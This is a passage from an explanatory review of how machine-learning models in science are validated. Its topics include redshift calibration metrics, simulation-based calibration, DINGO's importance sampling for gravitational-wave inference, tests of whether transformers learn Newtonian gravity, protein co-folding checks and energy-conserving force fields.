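But trainZ had the flattest histogram of all, beating every real code on each of the three statistics Schmidt and colleagues used to measure flatness. Let $F(z)$ be the share of training galaxies with redshifts below $z$. For trainZ, $u$ is always $F(z_{\text{true}})$. The test galaxies come from the same population as the training galaxies, so a tenth of them have $F(z_{\text{true}})$ below 0.1, another tenth have it between 0.1 and 0.2, and so on. The histogram is flat because the training set is representative, regardless of the galaxies'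 colours.

trainZ also did well on a quantity that cosmologists need. When the team averaged the distributions of all the galaxies to estimate the overall redshift distribution, trainZ beat all but one of the codes. It met the Dark Energy Science Collaboration's ten-year limits on errors in the mean and spread, which only two of the eleven real codes did. However, the collaboration set those limits for groups of galaxies sorted by redshift, and trainZ can't sort galaxies because it gives them all the same estimate. Less extreme versions do have a use. Some surveys estimate the redshift distribution of a group from training galaxies with similar colours.

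### A score that exposes trainZ

Plotting one best redshift for each galaxy against the true value exposes trainZ immediately, because the plot is a horizontal line. To judge whole distributions, the team used the *conditional density estimation loss*, or CDE loss. This is the squared difference between the reported distribution $\hat{f}$ and the correct one $f$, integrated over redshift and averaged over galaxies. Nobody knows $f$ for these galaxies, but expanding the square shows that ranking the codes doesn't require it:

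$$L = E\left[\int \hat{f}(z \mid x)^2\,dz\right] - 2\,E\left[\hat{f}(z_{\text{true}} \mid x)\right] + K$$

The first term depends only on the reported distributions. The second is the average density the code placed at the true redshift, and it replaces the product of $f$ and $\hat{f}$ because the true redshifts are draws from $f$. The constant $K$ contains only $f$ and is the same for every code, so the team left it out. The loss can therefore identify the best code but not measure how far that code is from perfect.

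| Code | Galaxies with $u$ below 0.0001 or above 0.9999 (ideal: 0.02%) | CDE loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| FlexZBoost | 2.02% | −10.60 |
| CMNN | 0.34% | −10.43 |
| GPz | 0.58% | −9.93 |
| SkyNet | 0.01% | −7.89 |
| ANNz2 | 2.65% | −6.88 |
| LePhare | 4.86% | −1.66 |
| trainZ | 0.02% | −0.83 |

An accurate bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$ has a CDE loss of about $-0.28/\sigma$. FlexZBoost's score matches that of accurate bell curves with a standard deviation of 0.027, and trainZ's matches that of curves with a standard deviation of 0.34.

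The CDE loss has a weakness too. FlexZBoost has the best loss, yet about 2% of true redshifts lie at the extreme edges of its distributions or outside them, a hundred times more than there should be. The loss barely penalises this, because a density of zero at the true redshift adds nothing to the second term. Under the logarithmic score, one galaxy with zero density at its true redshift would make the total infinite. Someone looking for rare, very distant galaxies might therefore prefer CMNN, which uses the redshifts of training galaxies with similar colours and has almost as good a loss.

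The rankings also depended on what each code's developers designed it to do. FlexZBoost's training minimizes the CDE loss. ANNz2, which did well on the flatness statistics, gives extra weight during training to galaxies that help it match the right percentiles. Schmidt and colleagues had asked only for accurate distributions, and they expect that the people running the codes would have chosen other settings had they known the metrics. They conclude that each scientific use needs its own metric. The worked redshift specification guards against estimators like trainZ by comparing logarithmic scores rather than flatness.

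The real survey's training set will not be representative, and some of its redshifts will be wrong. With a biased training set, trainZ would fail the PIT test, but better codes might fail it too. Schmidt and colleagues therefore planned further tests with missing and incorrect training redshifts.

### Simulation-based calibration

Statisticians use a similar test for any model that returns samples from a posterior. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, described the general procedure:

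1. Draw a true value of the parameter from the prior.
2. Simulate data with that value.
3. Give the data to the model and draw, for example, 99 samples from the posterior it reports.
4. Count how many of the samples are smaller than the true value. This count, the *rank*, can be anything from 0 to 99.
5. Repeat many times and check that all 100 ranks occur equally often.

If the posterior is correct, the true value and the 99 samples all come from the same distribution given the data, so the true value is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks. With many samples, the rank divided by the number of samples is the PIT value. The repetition in step 5 is essential because, as *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) points out, a true value falls outside a correct 95% interval 5% of the time, and Bayesian intervals are in general calibrated only on average over the prior.

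A model that always returns the prior passes, because its 99 samples and the true value from step 1 all come from the prior, which again makes all the ranks equally likely. Many statisticians thought the method could never detect this failure. Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, showed that the method misses it because it ranks the parameter itself. One can instead rank a quantity that also depends on the data, and they recommend the likelihood, which measures how well a parameter value fits the data.

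Suppose the prior is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the data are a single reading of the parameter with an error of 0.1. The true value will usually lie close to the reading. Of 99 random draws from the prior, on average only about 4 will be closer to the reading than the true value is, and so have a higher likelihood. If the draws came from the correct posterior, about half would. A few dozen simulations are enough to see the difference.

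This version needs a formula for the likelihood, and many simulations, including CAMELS, don't have one. An older remedy is to sort the simulated cases into groups by their data and check the ranks in each group. trainZ would fail this check, because nearly all galaxies whose colours indicate a high redshift would have PIT values near 1.

A failed test shows that the simulation code, the statistical model and the algorithm are inconsistent, but not which one is at fault. Like other closure tests, the method can't detect differences between the simulation and nature.

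### Overconfident posteriors

In *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021) tested seven algorithms that estimate posteriors from simulations. The seven test problems included particle collisions, an epidemic, streams of stars and merging black holes. The team measured *expected coverage*, which at a credibility level of 95% is how often the smallest region containing 95% of the reported probability also contains the true value. If this coverage is below 95%, the algorithm is overconfident.

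Every algorithm was overconfident in at least one setting. The problem tended to be worse with fewer simulations, but even 131,072 did not always prevent it. It was also worse for algorithms that run new simulations for each observation, concentrating on the parameter values that seem most promising. An early mistake can rule out the correct values, so later simulations never explore them. These algorithms are also hard to test, because measuring their coverage means repeating the whole procedure for many observations. The team used 300 observations, which took an average of about 2,800 days of processor time per algorithm, compared with about 200 days for networks that train once and can then handle any observation.

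Hermans and colleagues argue that scientists should prefer posteriors that are too wide to ones that are too narrow, because a posterior that is too narrow can exclude the truth and send research in the wrong direction, while one that is too wide only fails to exclude some wrong values. Common accuracy measures do not account for this difference. In one of their illustrations, a classifier distinguishes a posterior that is too narrow from the correct one exactly as well as it distinguishes one that is too wide. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) repeats the argument and calls avoiding overconfidence a more realistic aim than producing perfect posteriors.

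The argument is convincing for a single measurement but less so for catalogues. Suppose that the measured ages of a group of stars vary by 1.3 billion years and the measurement error is 0.5 billion. The true ages then vary by $\sqrt{1.3^2 - 0.5^2} = 1.2$ billion years. If the model overstates its error as 1.2 billion, the same calculation gives a true variation of only 0.5 billion. Error bars that are cautious for each star can therefore make the ages of the group look much more uniform than they are.

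As one remedy, the team averaged the posteriors of five networks trained from different random starts. The averaged posterior's variance is the mean of the five variances plus the variance of the five means, so it is wider when the means differ. Its coverage was consistently higher than that of a typical single network, though sometimes still too low. Training each network on a different random resample of the simulations helped less reliably, perhaps because each network then had fewer distinct examples.

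The prior has perfect expected coverage, so this test can't detect trainZ either. Hermans and colleagues therefore recommend also measuring how much information the posterior adds, by averaging the posterior's log density at the true value minus the prior's log density there. This average is zero for a model that returns the prior.

### Random reference points

Coverage tests usually require the model's probability density at any given point, but some generative models can only produce samples. Lemos, Coogan and colleagues (2023), in *Sampling-Based Accuracy Testing of Posterior Estimators for General Inference*, proposed a test that needs only samples. For each simulation, one picks a random reference point in parameter space and calculates the fraction of posterior samples that lie closer to it than the true value does. If the posterior is correct, these fractions are spread evenly between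 0 and 1.

The test can find errors that ordinary coverage checks miss. The team constructed a posterior whose bias grew with distance from the centre of the parameter range, but whose usual smallest regions still had perfect coverage. The random reference points revealed the bias. The test also works with many parameters. In a simplified problem of reconstructing the image of a distant galaxy from its distorted light, with 256 unknown pixels, 500 simulations were enough to tell an exact method from a slightly biased one.

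Lemos and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, an estimator must be correct if it passes the test for every way of choosing the reference points from the data. The reference points need to depend on the data, as one experiment shows. A model returned the prior even though the data consisted of 50 precise readings. It still passed when the reference points were chosen without regard to the data, because the distance to such a point has the same distribution for prior samples and for true values. It failed when each reference point was the first reading plus a random number. Users have to decide whether to make the reference points depend on the data, but doing so takes so little extra work that there is little reason not to.

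### Coverage on average and coverage in each case

Most of these tests check averages. Suppose nine tenths of the galaxies in a survey are bright, and a model's 90% intervals contain the true redshift for 99% of the bright galaxies but only 9% of the faint ones. The overall coverage is $0.9 \times 0.99 + 0.1 \times 0.09 = 0.90$, which matches the stated 90%, even though the intervals are nearly useless for faint galaxies.

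*Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026), part of the VERaiPHY series, calls the overall figure *marginal* coverage and the figure for a given input *conditional* coverage. A popular method called conformal prediction sets aside some labelled examples, measures the model's errors on them, and makes the intervals wide enough to cover the desired share. It guarantees marginal coverage for any model, as long as new cases resemble the examples set aside. No method can guarantee conditional coverage for every input without further assumptions about the data, but researchers can check coverage in the groups that matter to them, such as faint galaxies, if they have enough labelled examples in each.

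Haußmann and colleagues recommend combining coverage and calibration tests with tests for bias and with *proper scoring rules*. These rules, which include the logarithmic score and the CDE loss, give the best expected score when the reported distribution is the true one. They also want researchers to state what an uncertainty refers to and where it comes from. Variation between training runs shrinks with better training or averaging, and the effect of limited data shrinks with more data. A different remedy is needed when a model is too simple or is applied outside its training conditions, and in either case the reported uncertainty may not increase.

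### Checking one gravitational-wave event at a time

Astronomers can check a redshift later by taking a spectrum. They have no second way to measure the masses of two black holes that merged a billion light-years away, but they can check the posterior for each event directly, which is impossible with galaxy colours.

Merging black holes send out gravitational waves, which the LIGO and Virgo detectors record as tiny changes in length. About fifteen numbers describe a merger, including the two masses, the spins, the distance and the position on the sky. For any choice of these numbers, physicists can calculate the expected signal, subtract it from the data, and work out how probable the remainder would be as detector noise. This gives the likelihood, and multiplying it by the prior gives the posterior up to a constant factor. Standard programs need a very large number of these calculations,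 and analyzing a single event with one of the more detailed signal models would take several months.

DINGO is a neural network that learns from simulated signals to produce posterior samples directly. In its first version, described in *Real-time gravitational-wave science with neural posterior estimation* (2021), it analysed eight real events 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than standard methods and agreed with them closely. Users still had to run the slow method to know whether a particular result was right. Dax, Green and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Importance Sampling for Rapid and Reliable Gravitational-Wave Inference*, solved this with *importance sampling*. They draw $n$ samples $\theta_i$ from the network's distribution $q$ and give each one a weight:

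$$w_i = \frac{p(d \mid \theta_i)\,p(\theta_i)}{q(\theta_i \mid d)}$$

The numerator is the likelihood times the prior, and the denominator is the density that the network assigned to the sample. If the network is perfect, all the weights are equal. Otherwise, the weights correct the result by counting samples more where the network gave too little probability and less where it gave too much. The *sample efficiency* measures how unequal the weights are:

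$$\epsilon = \frac{n_{\text{eff}}}{n}, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Suppose the correct posterior puts a merger in the northern sky with probability 0.6 and in the southern sky with probability 0.4, but the network reports 0.9 and 0.1. Of 100 samples, 90 are northern with weight $0.6/0.9 = 0.67$, and 10 are southern with weight $0.4/0.1 = 4$. The northern weights add up to 60 and the southern weights to 40, which restores the correct probabilities. The squared weights add up to 200, so $n_{\text{eff}} = 100^2/200 = 50$ and the efficiency is 50%. The corrected result is about as precise as 50 samples from the true posterior.

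If the network had put every sample in the north, all the weights would be 0.6 and the efficiency would be 100%, even though the result would leave out the southern sky. Importance sampling can't correct for places the network never samples. DINGO's training makes such gaps unlikely because it minimizes the logarithmic score, which becomes infinite if the network gives zero probability to a true value. Another check is the average weight, which estimates the *evidence*, the overall probability of the data under the model, and comes out too low if the network misses part of the posterior. In the example it would be 0.6 instead of 1.

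Dax and colleagues compared DINGO's evidence values for two events with those from a standard program. The standard program's values were higher by 0.9 and 1.7 of its standard errors, which could be chance or a sign that DINGO had missed something. For the event with the larger difference, they applied importance sampling to the standard program's own samples, and the resulting log evidence agreed with DINGO's to within 0.01. They note that this second test is not fully independent.

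### What low efficiencies flagged

The team analysed 42 black-hole mergers with each of two signal models. The median efficiency was 10.9% for one model and 4.4% for the other. At 10.9%, 100,000 samples yield about 10,900 effective ones. Standard methods are often a hundred times less efficient.

Low values had several causes:

- **Unusual data.** Several events with low efficiency coincided with *glitches*, short bursts of detector noise. One event, GW200129, had efficiencies of 0.1% and 0.4%. It contained a glitch, and its black holes may also have wobbled in a way that neither signal model describes well. A stretch of data with a glitch and no signal scored about 0.001%.
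- **No real signal.** GW200322, at 0.1% or less, may have been only a random fluctuation of the noise.
- **The edge of the training range.** DINGO also had some trouble with masses near the lowest values in its training set.
- **Deliberate deception.** The team altered pure noise until the network reported nearly the same posterior as for GW150914, the first merger ever detected. The efficiency was 0.006%, compared with 1.48% for the same network on the real event.

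The method also revealed a failure much like trainZ's. DINGO had trouble learning the phase of the wave, one of the fifteen numbers, and often returned the prior for it. The phase has little physical interest but affects the likelihood. The failure hardly affected the other parameters but greatly reduced the efficiency. The team now leaves the phase out of the network and calculates it from the likelihood for each sample.

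A low efficiency is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove the published numbers are wrong. Errors in any of the fifteen dimensions can lower the efficiency, so the distribution of a single mass can be accurate even when the efficiency is poor. The efficiency can also be overestimated when there are few samples, because a rare sample with an enormous weight may not have been drawn yet. Dax and colleagues therefore recommend checking, for events with low efficiency, that the estimated evidence stabilizes as the number of samples grows.

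### Neutron stars in one second

Speed matters more for merging neutron stars because they can also produce light, which telescopes have to find before it fades. Their signals last for minutes, but DINGO became unreliable for signals longer than about 16 seconds. *Real-time gravitational-wave inference for binary neutron stars using machine learning* (Dax, Green and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2025) used a quick estimate of one combination of the two masses to remove most of the signal's predictable oscillation, which shrank the data about a hundredfold. The network then infers all 17 parameters, including how easily each star deforms, in about one second.

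Average efficiency ranged from 31.0% to 48.5% across four sets of tests. For the two real neutron-star mergers then known, the method reproduced the published results. It can also start before the stars collide and update its estimate as data arrive. In simulations, the area of sky it identified for telescopes to search was typically 30% smaller than with the fast method already in use.

Telescopes detected light from one of the two events, GW170817, and so found its exact sky position, which provides independent evidence that black-hole mergers lack. In the analysis of pre-merger data, that position lay in the tail of the network's distribution for it. This can happen by chance, but Dax and colleagues point out that a loud glitch overlapped the signal and could be the reason. Importance sampling could not have corrected an error caused by the glitch, because the likelihood assumes noise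 without glitches.

### Errors in the assumed signal and noise

The weights compare the network with the posterior that follows from an assumed signal model and an assumed kind of noise. They are therefore an unusually strong form of verification, but they provide little evidence about whether the assumptions hold. If analysts assumed half the real noise level, the exact posterior under that assumption would be about half as wide as it should be, and its 90% intervals would contain the truth only about 59% of the time. A network trained on the same assumption would reproduce this posterior, and the efficiency could still be 100%.

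The glitches in the black-hole study don't contradict this. DINGO's efficiency fell because the data differed from its training examples, so its answer no longer matched the likelihood. The weights then corrected the answer towards a likelihood that was wrong for those data. *Machine Learning Meets High-Energy Nuclear Physics* (2026), a review, therefore recommends that researchers who report gains in speed also report their signal assumptions and their robustness to detector noise.

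Analysts can also test the assumptions by subtracting the best-fitting signal and checking whether the remainder looks like ordinary noise. Modrák and colleagues recommend such residual checks alongside simulation-based calibration. Analysts can compare the evidence for two signal models, though this shows only which model fits better. They can also widen the signal model. *Rapid Multiparameter Gravitational-Wave Tests of General Relativity with Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) adds parameters that describe departures from Einstein's theory and uses DINGO with importance sampling to infer them together with the usual ones. This analysis could detect those departures, but an error of another kind could go unnoticed or be mistaken for one of them.

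The most direct way to improve the treatment of noise is to train the network on signals added to real detector recordings, including glitches. This would bring the design closer to the ideal and make the posterior more realistic. But nobody has an exact formula for the probability of real noise, and the importance weights can't be calculated without one, so astronomers would lose the check on each event. They would have to rely on coverage tests with recordings the network had not seen, which can show that its intervals are right on average but not that they are right for a particular event.

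## Experiments on whether a model has learned the physical law

DINGO's importance weights can show that a posterior is right even though nobody knows how the network produced it. Scientists sometimes also hope that a network trained only to predict will learn the law behind the data, so that they can use it on new kinds of problem. In the classic example from astronomy, Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which predicted their positions very well. Newton's law of gravity explained the ellipses and also applied to tides, comets and falling stones.

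"Predict the positions of planets" and "learn the law of gravity" are different ideal specifications. A team could easily use the same design for both, with recorded orbits as training data and position error as the loss.

### Ten million solar systems

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the kind of network behind chatbots, on 10 million simulated solar systems. Each had one star and up to ten planets, which moved under the star's gravity without pulling on one another. The network received the positions at intervals of a week or six months and learned to predict the next position. The team rounded each coordinate to one of 7,000 values, which the network processed like words, because this worked better than using exact numbers.

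The network performed excellently against its design specification. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. Its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a forecast that left every planet where it was when predicting one step ahead, and still about 1,000 times smaller at a hundred steps.

To find out whether it had also learned Newtonian mechanics, Vafa and colleagues looked at how it generalised from a few examples of something new. In Newton's theory, everything about an orbit follows from its *state*: the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. A network that had organised its knowledge around the state should find it easy to learn other quantities that depend on the state. Their test, the *inductive bias probe*, has five steps:

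1. Choose a random linear function of the state, and calculate its value for 100 examples. Repeat this to make 100 small data sets.
2. Take a fresh copy of the orbit network for each data set and train it a little further on those examples, which is called *fine-tuning*.
3. Run all 100 copies on the same new inputs.
4. For each pair of inputs, measure how similar the copies' predictions are.
5. Compare the result with an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state and learns from the same examples.

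If $m_D(x)$ is the prediction for input $x$ by the copy trained on data set $D$, the similarity of two inputs is

$$I(x_i,x_j) = -\frac{1}{100}\sum_{D}\left[m_D(x_i)-m_D(x_j)\right]^2$$

This is zero if every copy gives both inputs the same value. The probe checks whether the network treats two inputs alike when the oracle does, and differently when the oracle does. It doesn't score the predictions as right or wrong, because many functions fit 100 examples. Both checks are necessary, because a network that gave every input the same value would do perfectly on pairs with similar states, much as trainZ passed the PIT test.

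The orbit network did badly on both. It often gave similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

### Five laws of gravity

Vafa and colleagues then tested the network on the gravitational force itself. They fine-tuned it on the true forces at 1% of the points for the planets of our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly.

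In a larger test, they fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the force in thousands of systems. They then ran *symbolic regression* on its predictions. Symbolic regression is a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. The correct formula was $F \propto m_1m_2/r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and $r$ is the distance between them. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't contain the distance.

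A control experiment used the true states with a very simple method that predicts each force from the two most similar known cases. The search then found Newton's law in all five samples, so neither the data nor the search caused the earlier failure.

The control had an advantage, though, because it received the masses. A planet's own mass cancels out of its acceleration, so a planet that pulls on nothing else follows the same path whatever its mass. The transformer received only paths, so it could not have inferred most of the planets' masses. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two known forces from each test system in the fine-tuning data. Two other results are better evidence. In the test on our own solar system, they rescaled the forces so that the masses no longer mattered, and the network still failed. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses,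 whose motions do reveal the masses, and the search returned $F \propto m_1e^{-r}$.

### A network with forces built in

A different kind of network had already recovered Newton's law. Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, used 30 years of positions for the Sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all. They built on *Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks* (2019), which pointed out that the parts of a graph neural network can correspond to the parts of classical mechanics. Each body is a point, and each pair of bodies has a link. A small neural network calculates a vector $e_{ij}$ for the link from body $j$ to body $i$, and the predicted acceleration of body $i$ is

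$$a_i = \frac{1}{v_i}\sum_{j\neq i} e_{ij}, \qquad e_{ij} = -e_{ji}$$

Each body has its own number $v_i$, which is adjusted in training along with the other parameters. The equation on the left is Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration. The one on the right is his third law, that every force has an equal and opposite counterpart. The network's design therefore already included forces and masses, and training had to determine only how the force depends on distance and mass, and how heavy each body is.

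After training, the error in the predicted accelerations was around 0.2%. Symbolic regression on the link network compared more than 100 million candidate formulas, and Newton's law scored highest. The learned masses were wrong by 9.1% on average. When the team replaced the link network with the formula and fitted the masses again, their average error fell to 1.6%. The largest errors were for bodies such as Mercury and Venus, which have no moons and hardly affect anything else in the data. The same problem arose with the planets' masses in the transformer experiment.

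Lemos and colleagues state that they could recover the law only because they had assumed so much. Besides Newton's two laws, they assumed that physics is the same in every place and direction, and they helped the network by using logarithms of distances. The positions came from NASA's HORIZONS service, which calculates them with a gravitational model fitted to observations, although Lemos and colleagues describe their data as real observations. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the method can extract a law from clean data that obey it, but weaker evidence that it would work on raw telescope measurements.

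### Ellipses or forces

The two experiments differ in too many ways to tell which difference mattered. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) replied to Vafa and colleagues by changing the transformer a little at a time.

Liu and colleagues first blamed the rounding of positions. When each coordinate is a word in a vocabulary, the network has to learn from scratch that value 3,500 lies next to value 3,501. They examined the transformer that Vafa's team had released and found that it had learned this only roughly. In its internal coding of positions, a circular orbit became a blurred cloud. Without accurate positions, a network can't calculate the accurate distances it needs to work out the force.

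Rounding has another effect, which a short calculation shows. If the time step $\Delta t$ is short, Newton's theory gives the next position from the last two:

$$r_{i+1} \approx 2r_i - r_{i-1} + a(r_i)\,\Delta t^2$$

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last term is the effect of gravity. For Earth and a step of one week, this term is about 2.2 million kilometres, close to Vafa and colleagues' rounding interval of 2.1 million. At Neptune's distance from the Sun, it is 900 times smaller, so rounding hides it completely. A network with these inputs has to combine many positions to predict well, and calculating the force at each moment would do little to improve its predictions.

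Liu and colleagues therefore used exact coordinates. Small errors then built up until the predicted planet fell into its sun or flew away, which may be why Vafa's team had found that exact coordinates worked worse. Adding random noise to the inputs during training fixed this, and the new networks predicted orbits better than networks that used rounded coordinates.

But the networks still didn't learn forces very well. Changing how many earlier positions the network could use made the decisive difference. Liu and colleagues tested what each network had learned by trying to read physical quantities from its internal activity with a linear formula. They scored the result by $R^2$, which is 1 for a perfect reading.

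| Model | Relevant design choices | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer of Vafa and colleagues | Rounded positions, long history | No consistent force law |
| Transformer of Liu and colleagues, 100 positions | Exact positions, noise in training | Shape of the ellipse: $R^2$ about 0.998; force: about 0.9 |
| Transformer of Liu and colleagues, 2 positions | Exact positions, noise in training | Shape of the ellipse: $R^2$ about 0.9; force: about 0.999 |
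| Graph network of Lemos and colleagues | Newton's second and third laws built in | Newton's law of gravity |

Given a long history of positions, the network apparently fits an ellipse to them and continues it, as Kepler would have done. Given only two positions, it can't fit an ellipse so easily and has to work out the acceleration. The long-history network predicts more accurately because many positions average out the noise, so a team choosing by accuracy would pick the network that fits ellipses. The CAMELS networks involved a similar choice, since the inputs that scored best on one simulation code transferred worst to another.

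This is a convincing explanation of why a transformer might not learn forces, but Liu and colleagues made the problem easier by giving every orbit a single planet, the same central mass and the same time step. They also looked for forces inside the network instead of fine-tuning it on new tasks, so they haven't shown that their transformer would pass the inductive bias probe. They speculate that a network which calculates forces would cope better with unfamiliar situations. Simulating a passing star that changes a planet's velocity could test this, because the last two positions would soon lie on the new orbit while most of the last hundred would still lie on the old one.

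*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) demonstrates the effect of design with much less data. It fits two models to a few of Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars, the data that Kepler used. The first model fitted smooth curves to the planet's position in the sky over time, which captured the rhythm of the motion but did not represent an orbit. The second was restricted to ellipses around the Sun. It gave an eccentricity of 0.096 and a period of 687.05 days, close to the modern values of 0.093 and 687. This fit estimated the ellipse well, but it could not have shown that orbits are ellipses, because the model allowed no other shape.

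### Altered binding sites

Scientists in other fields have tested whether a model has learned physics by changing its input so that the physically correct answer changes. Many drugs are small molecules that work by binding in a pocket on a protein. Programs such as AlphaFold 3 predict the shape of the protein and the position of the small molecule together, and they do very well on standard tests. In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics of protein-ligand interactions*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) tested whether these programs respond to the chemistry of the pocket.

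One example was an enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule cells use to carry energy. They replaced the amino acids lining the binding pocket in three ways. Glycine, the smallest amino acid, removed most of the contacts that hold ATP in place. Phenylalanine, a bulky one, filled the space. The third version swapped each amino acid for one with very different chemical properties. ATP should no longer have bound in the same way, but the four programs they tested largely kept placing it in the original pocket, in some cases with atoms overlapping.

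Nobody had measured the structures of these altered proteins, so the expected answer came from chemical reasoning. That reasoning is strongest for the blocked pocket, because two atoms can't occupy the same space. One possible explanation is that the training data consist mostly of complexes that did form, so they include few examples of a molecule failing to bind. AlphaFold also relies on evolutionary history. Gambhir and colleagues explain that its design uses the fact that parts of a protein that touch tend to mutate together. A program that recognises the protein's family can put ATP in the usual place without calculating whether it still fits.

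*Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (2026) finds a related weakness in AlphaFold 3, which does not consistently capture how a mutation changes a protein's structure. The paper attributes this to the design specification, under which AlphaFold 3 learned mainly to reproduce one observed structure for each protein rather than the difference between a normal protein and its mutant. It suggests training on matched pairs and predicting the change directly.

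A good score on known complexes is therefore weak evidence of how well a model handles mutations in the pocket. These mutations matter to drug researchers because bacteria and tumours can become resistant to a drug by changing the place where it binds. A team could make the altered-pocket test an acceptance criterion. Before making a molecule, it could also check that the predicted position has no overlapping atoms and a plausible binding energy.

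### Forces that do not conserve energy

Chemists simulate materials by moving atoms in tiny steps under the forces between them. Quantum calculations of these forces are slow, so many groups use a trained surrogate. The traditional design predicts the energy $V$ of the atoms and obtains the forces from its slope, $F = -\nabla V$. This guarantees that moving the atoms around any closed path and back to the start takes no net work:

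$$\oint F\cdot dr = 0$$

A network can run faster if it predicts the forces directly, but then nothing guarantees that energy is conserved. Supporters of direct prediction argued that the network could learn energy conservation from the data. *The dark side of the forces* (Bigi and colleagues, 2024) tested such models in simulations and found problems including searches for stable structures that did not settle properly and unstable simulations of moving atoms.

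A simple example shows how a small error can do this. Suppose a spring pulls a particle towards a centre with force $kR$ at distance $R$, and the surrogate adds a sideways force of $\varepsilon R$. A particle on a circular path has energy $kR^2$ and gains $2\pi R \times \varepsilon R$ on each turn, so its energy grows by a fraction $2\pi\varepsilon/k$. If the sideways force is 0.1% of the true one, a test of force accuracy would show an error of only 0.1%, but the energy would grow by 0.6% per turn and double after about 110 turns. A particle that circles the other way loses energy, but over time the growing motion dominates. Bonds to hydrogen vibrate roughly once every 10 femtoseconds, so 110 vibrations take about a picosecond, and many simulations cover thousands of picoseconds.

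Bigi and colleagues warn that the lack of energy conservation is hard to monitor or correct during a simulation. They recommend training a network on direct forces first, because this is fast, and then fine-tuning it with forces derived from an energy. Chemists can use both kinds of force together in a simulation, which keeps nearly all the speed and avoids the unphysical effects.

A network that derives its forces from a predicted energy conserves energy for every arrangement of atoms, including untested ones, apart from small errors due to the size of the time step. No number of successful tests could establish this for a network that predicts forces directly. But the predicted energy can still be wrong, so the guarantee covers only one of the properties that chemists need.

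### Looking inside a network

The energy-based network conserves energy by design. For most other networks, researchers have to examine the trained model, mainly with feature attributions, probes and symbolic fits. Each of these methods supports a different kind of conclusion.

*Feature attributions* measure how much each input contributes to an output. The Shapley values described earlier are one example. For images, a *saliency map* shows how strongly the output would react to a small change in each pixel. Gambhir and colleagues stress that such maps describe the model's sensitivity and not the causes at work in nature. Even as descriptions of a model, attributions depend on how the researcher calculates them. Suppose that a network estimates a galaxy's distance $x_1$ from its colour and ignores its size, but that size and colour always go together in the data. To find the contribution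 of size, the researcher has to run the network with the colour missing. If the researcher fills in the colour that usually goes with that size, the output hardly changes, and size receives half the credit:

$$\phi_{\text{size}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(x_1 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(x_1 - x_1) = \tfrac{1}{2}x_1$$

(The average distance is set to zero here.) If the researcher fills in a random colour instead, size correctly receives no credit, but the network has to process combinations of size and colour that don't exist.

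A *probe*, in the more common sense of the word, is a small model used to predict some quantity from a network's internal activity. Liu and colleagues used linear probes. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Suppose one internal number $h_1$ encodes a planet's distance, another, $h_2$, encodes its mass, and the output is $3h_1$. A probe can read the mass perfectly from $h_2$, but setting $h_2$ to zero doesn't change the output. Unused information can remain because it was in the input and nothing in training pushed the network to remove it.

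To show that a network uses a quantity, researchers have to change that quantity inside the network and check whether the output changes as expected. Freeborn describes an example by Li and colleagues (2023), who trained a transformer on sequences of moves in the board game Othello. The training data included neither the board nor the rules, but a probe could decode the contents of each square from the network's internal activity with an error rate of about 2%. The researchers then altered that activity until the probe decoded a different board, and the predicted moves changed to ones that were legal on the altered board. This worked even for boards that can't occur in a real game.

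Vafa and colleagues also tested Othello networks and came to a less favourable conclusion. When they fine-tuned the networks on new tasks, the networks tended to treat two different boards alike if both allowed the same next moves. The two results are compatible because a network can use information about the board to predict moves, which is what it was trained to do, without basing everything it later learns on that information.

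By this standard, the evidence for Liu and colleagues' ellipses is incomplete. They used probes to read the shape of the orbit from the long-history network, but they did not change the internal value to see whether the predicted path changed with it. The evidence for forces in the two-position network is stronger because predicting the next position from the last two practically amounts to calculating the acceleration.

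A failed probe is also hard to interpret. Simple probes did poorly on the Othello network when researchers labelled the squares "black" and "white", but succeeded with "mine" and "theirs", which change meaning every turn.

Symbolic regression gives a formula that people can read and test on new problems. But the search always returns a formula, even if none of the permitted ones is right. Vafa and colleagues permitted sines, cosines and exponentials, which is why their failed fits look so strange. Repeating the search on different samples is a useful check, since in their experiment the transformer gave a different formula each time and the control gave the same one. A formula may also behave differently from the network it was fitted to. In Lemos and colleagues' experiment, Newton's law predicted the planets' motion better than the network did, so the formula is more useful as a hypothesis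 about nature than as a description of the network.

### Is it enough to check the outputs?

Philosophers of science call a model *opaque* if people can't follow how it reaches its results, and they disagree about how much this matters. In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, Eamon Duede (2023) argues that opacity often doesn't matter, because a network may only suggest an idea that scientists then justify by other means. In one of Duede's cases, mathematicians trained a network to predict one property of knots from others, used saliency to find the inputs that mattered, and then proved a theorem with a proof that doesn't depend on the network. Lemos and colleagues' experiment also fits this account, since anyone can test the formula for gravity without knowing where it came from. Duede's argument doesn't help a chemist who runs a simulation with learned forces, because the network's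 output is then the result, and there is no separate proof.

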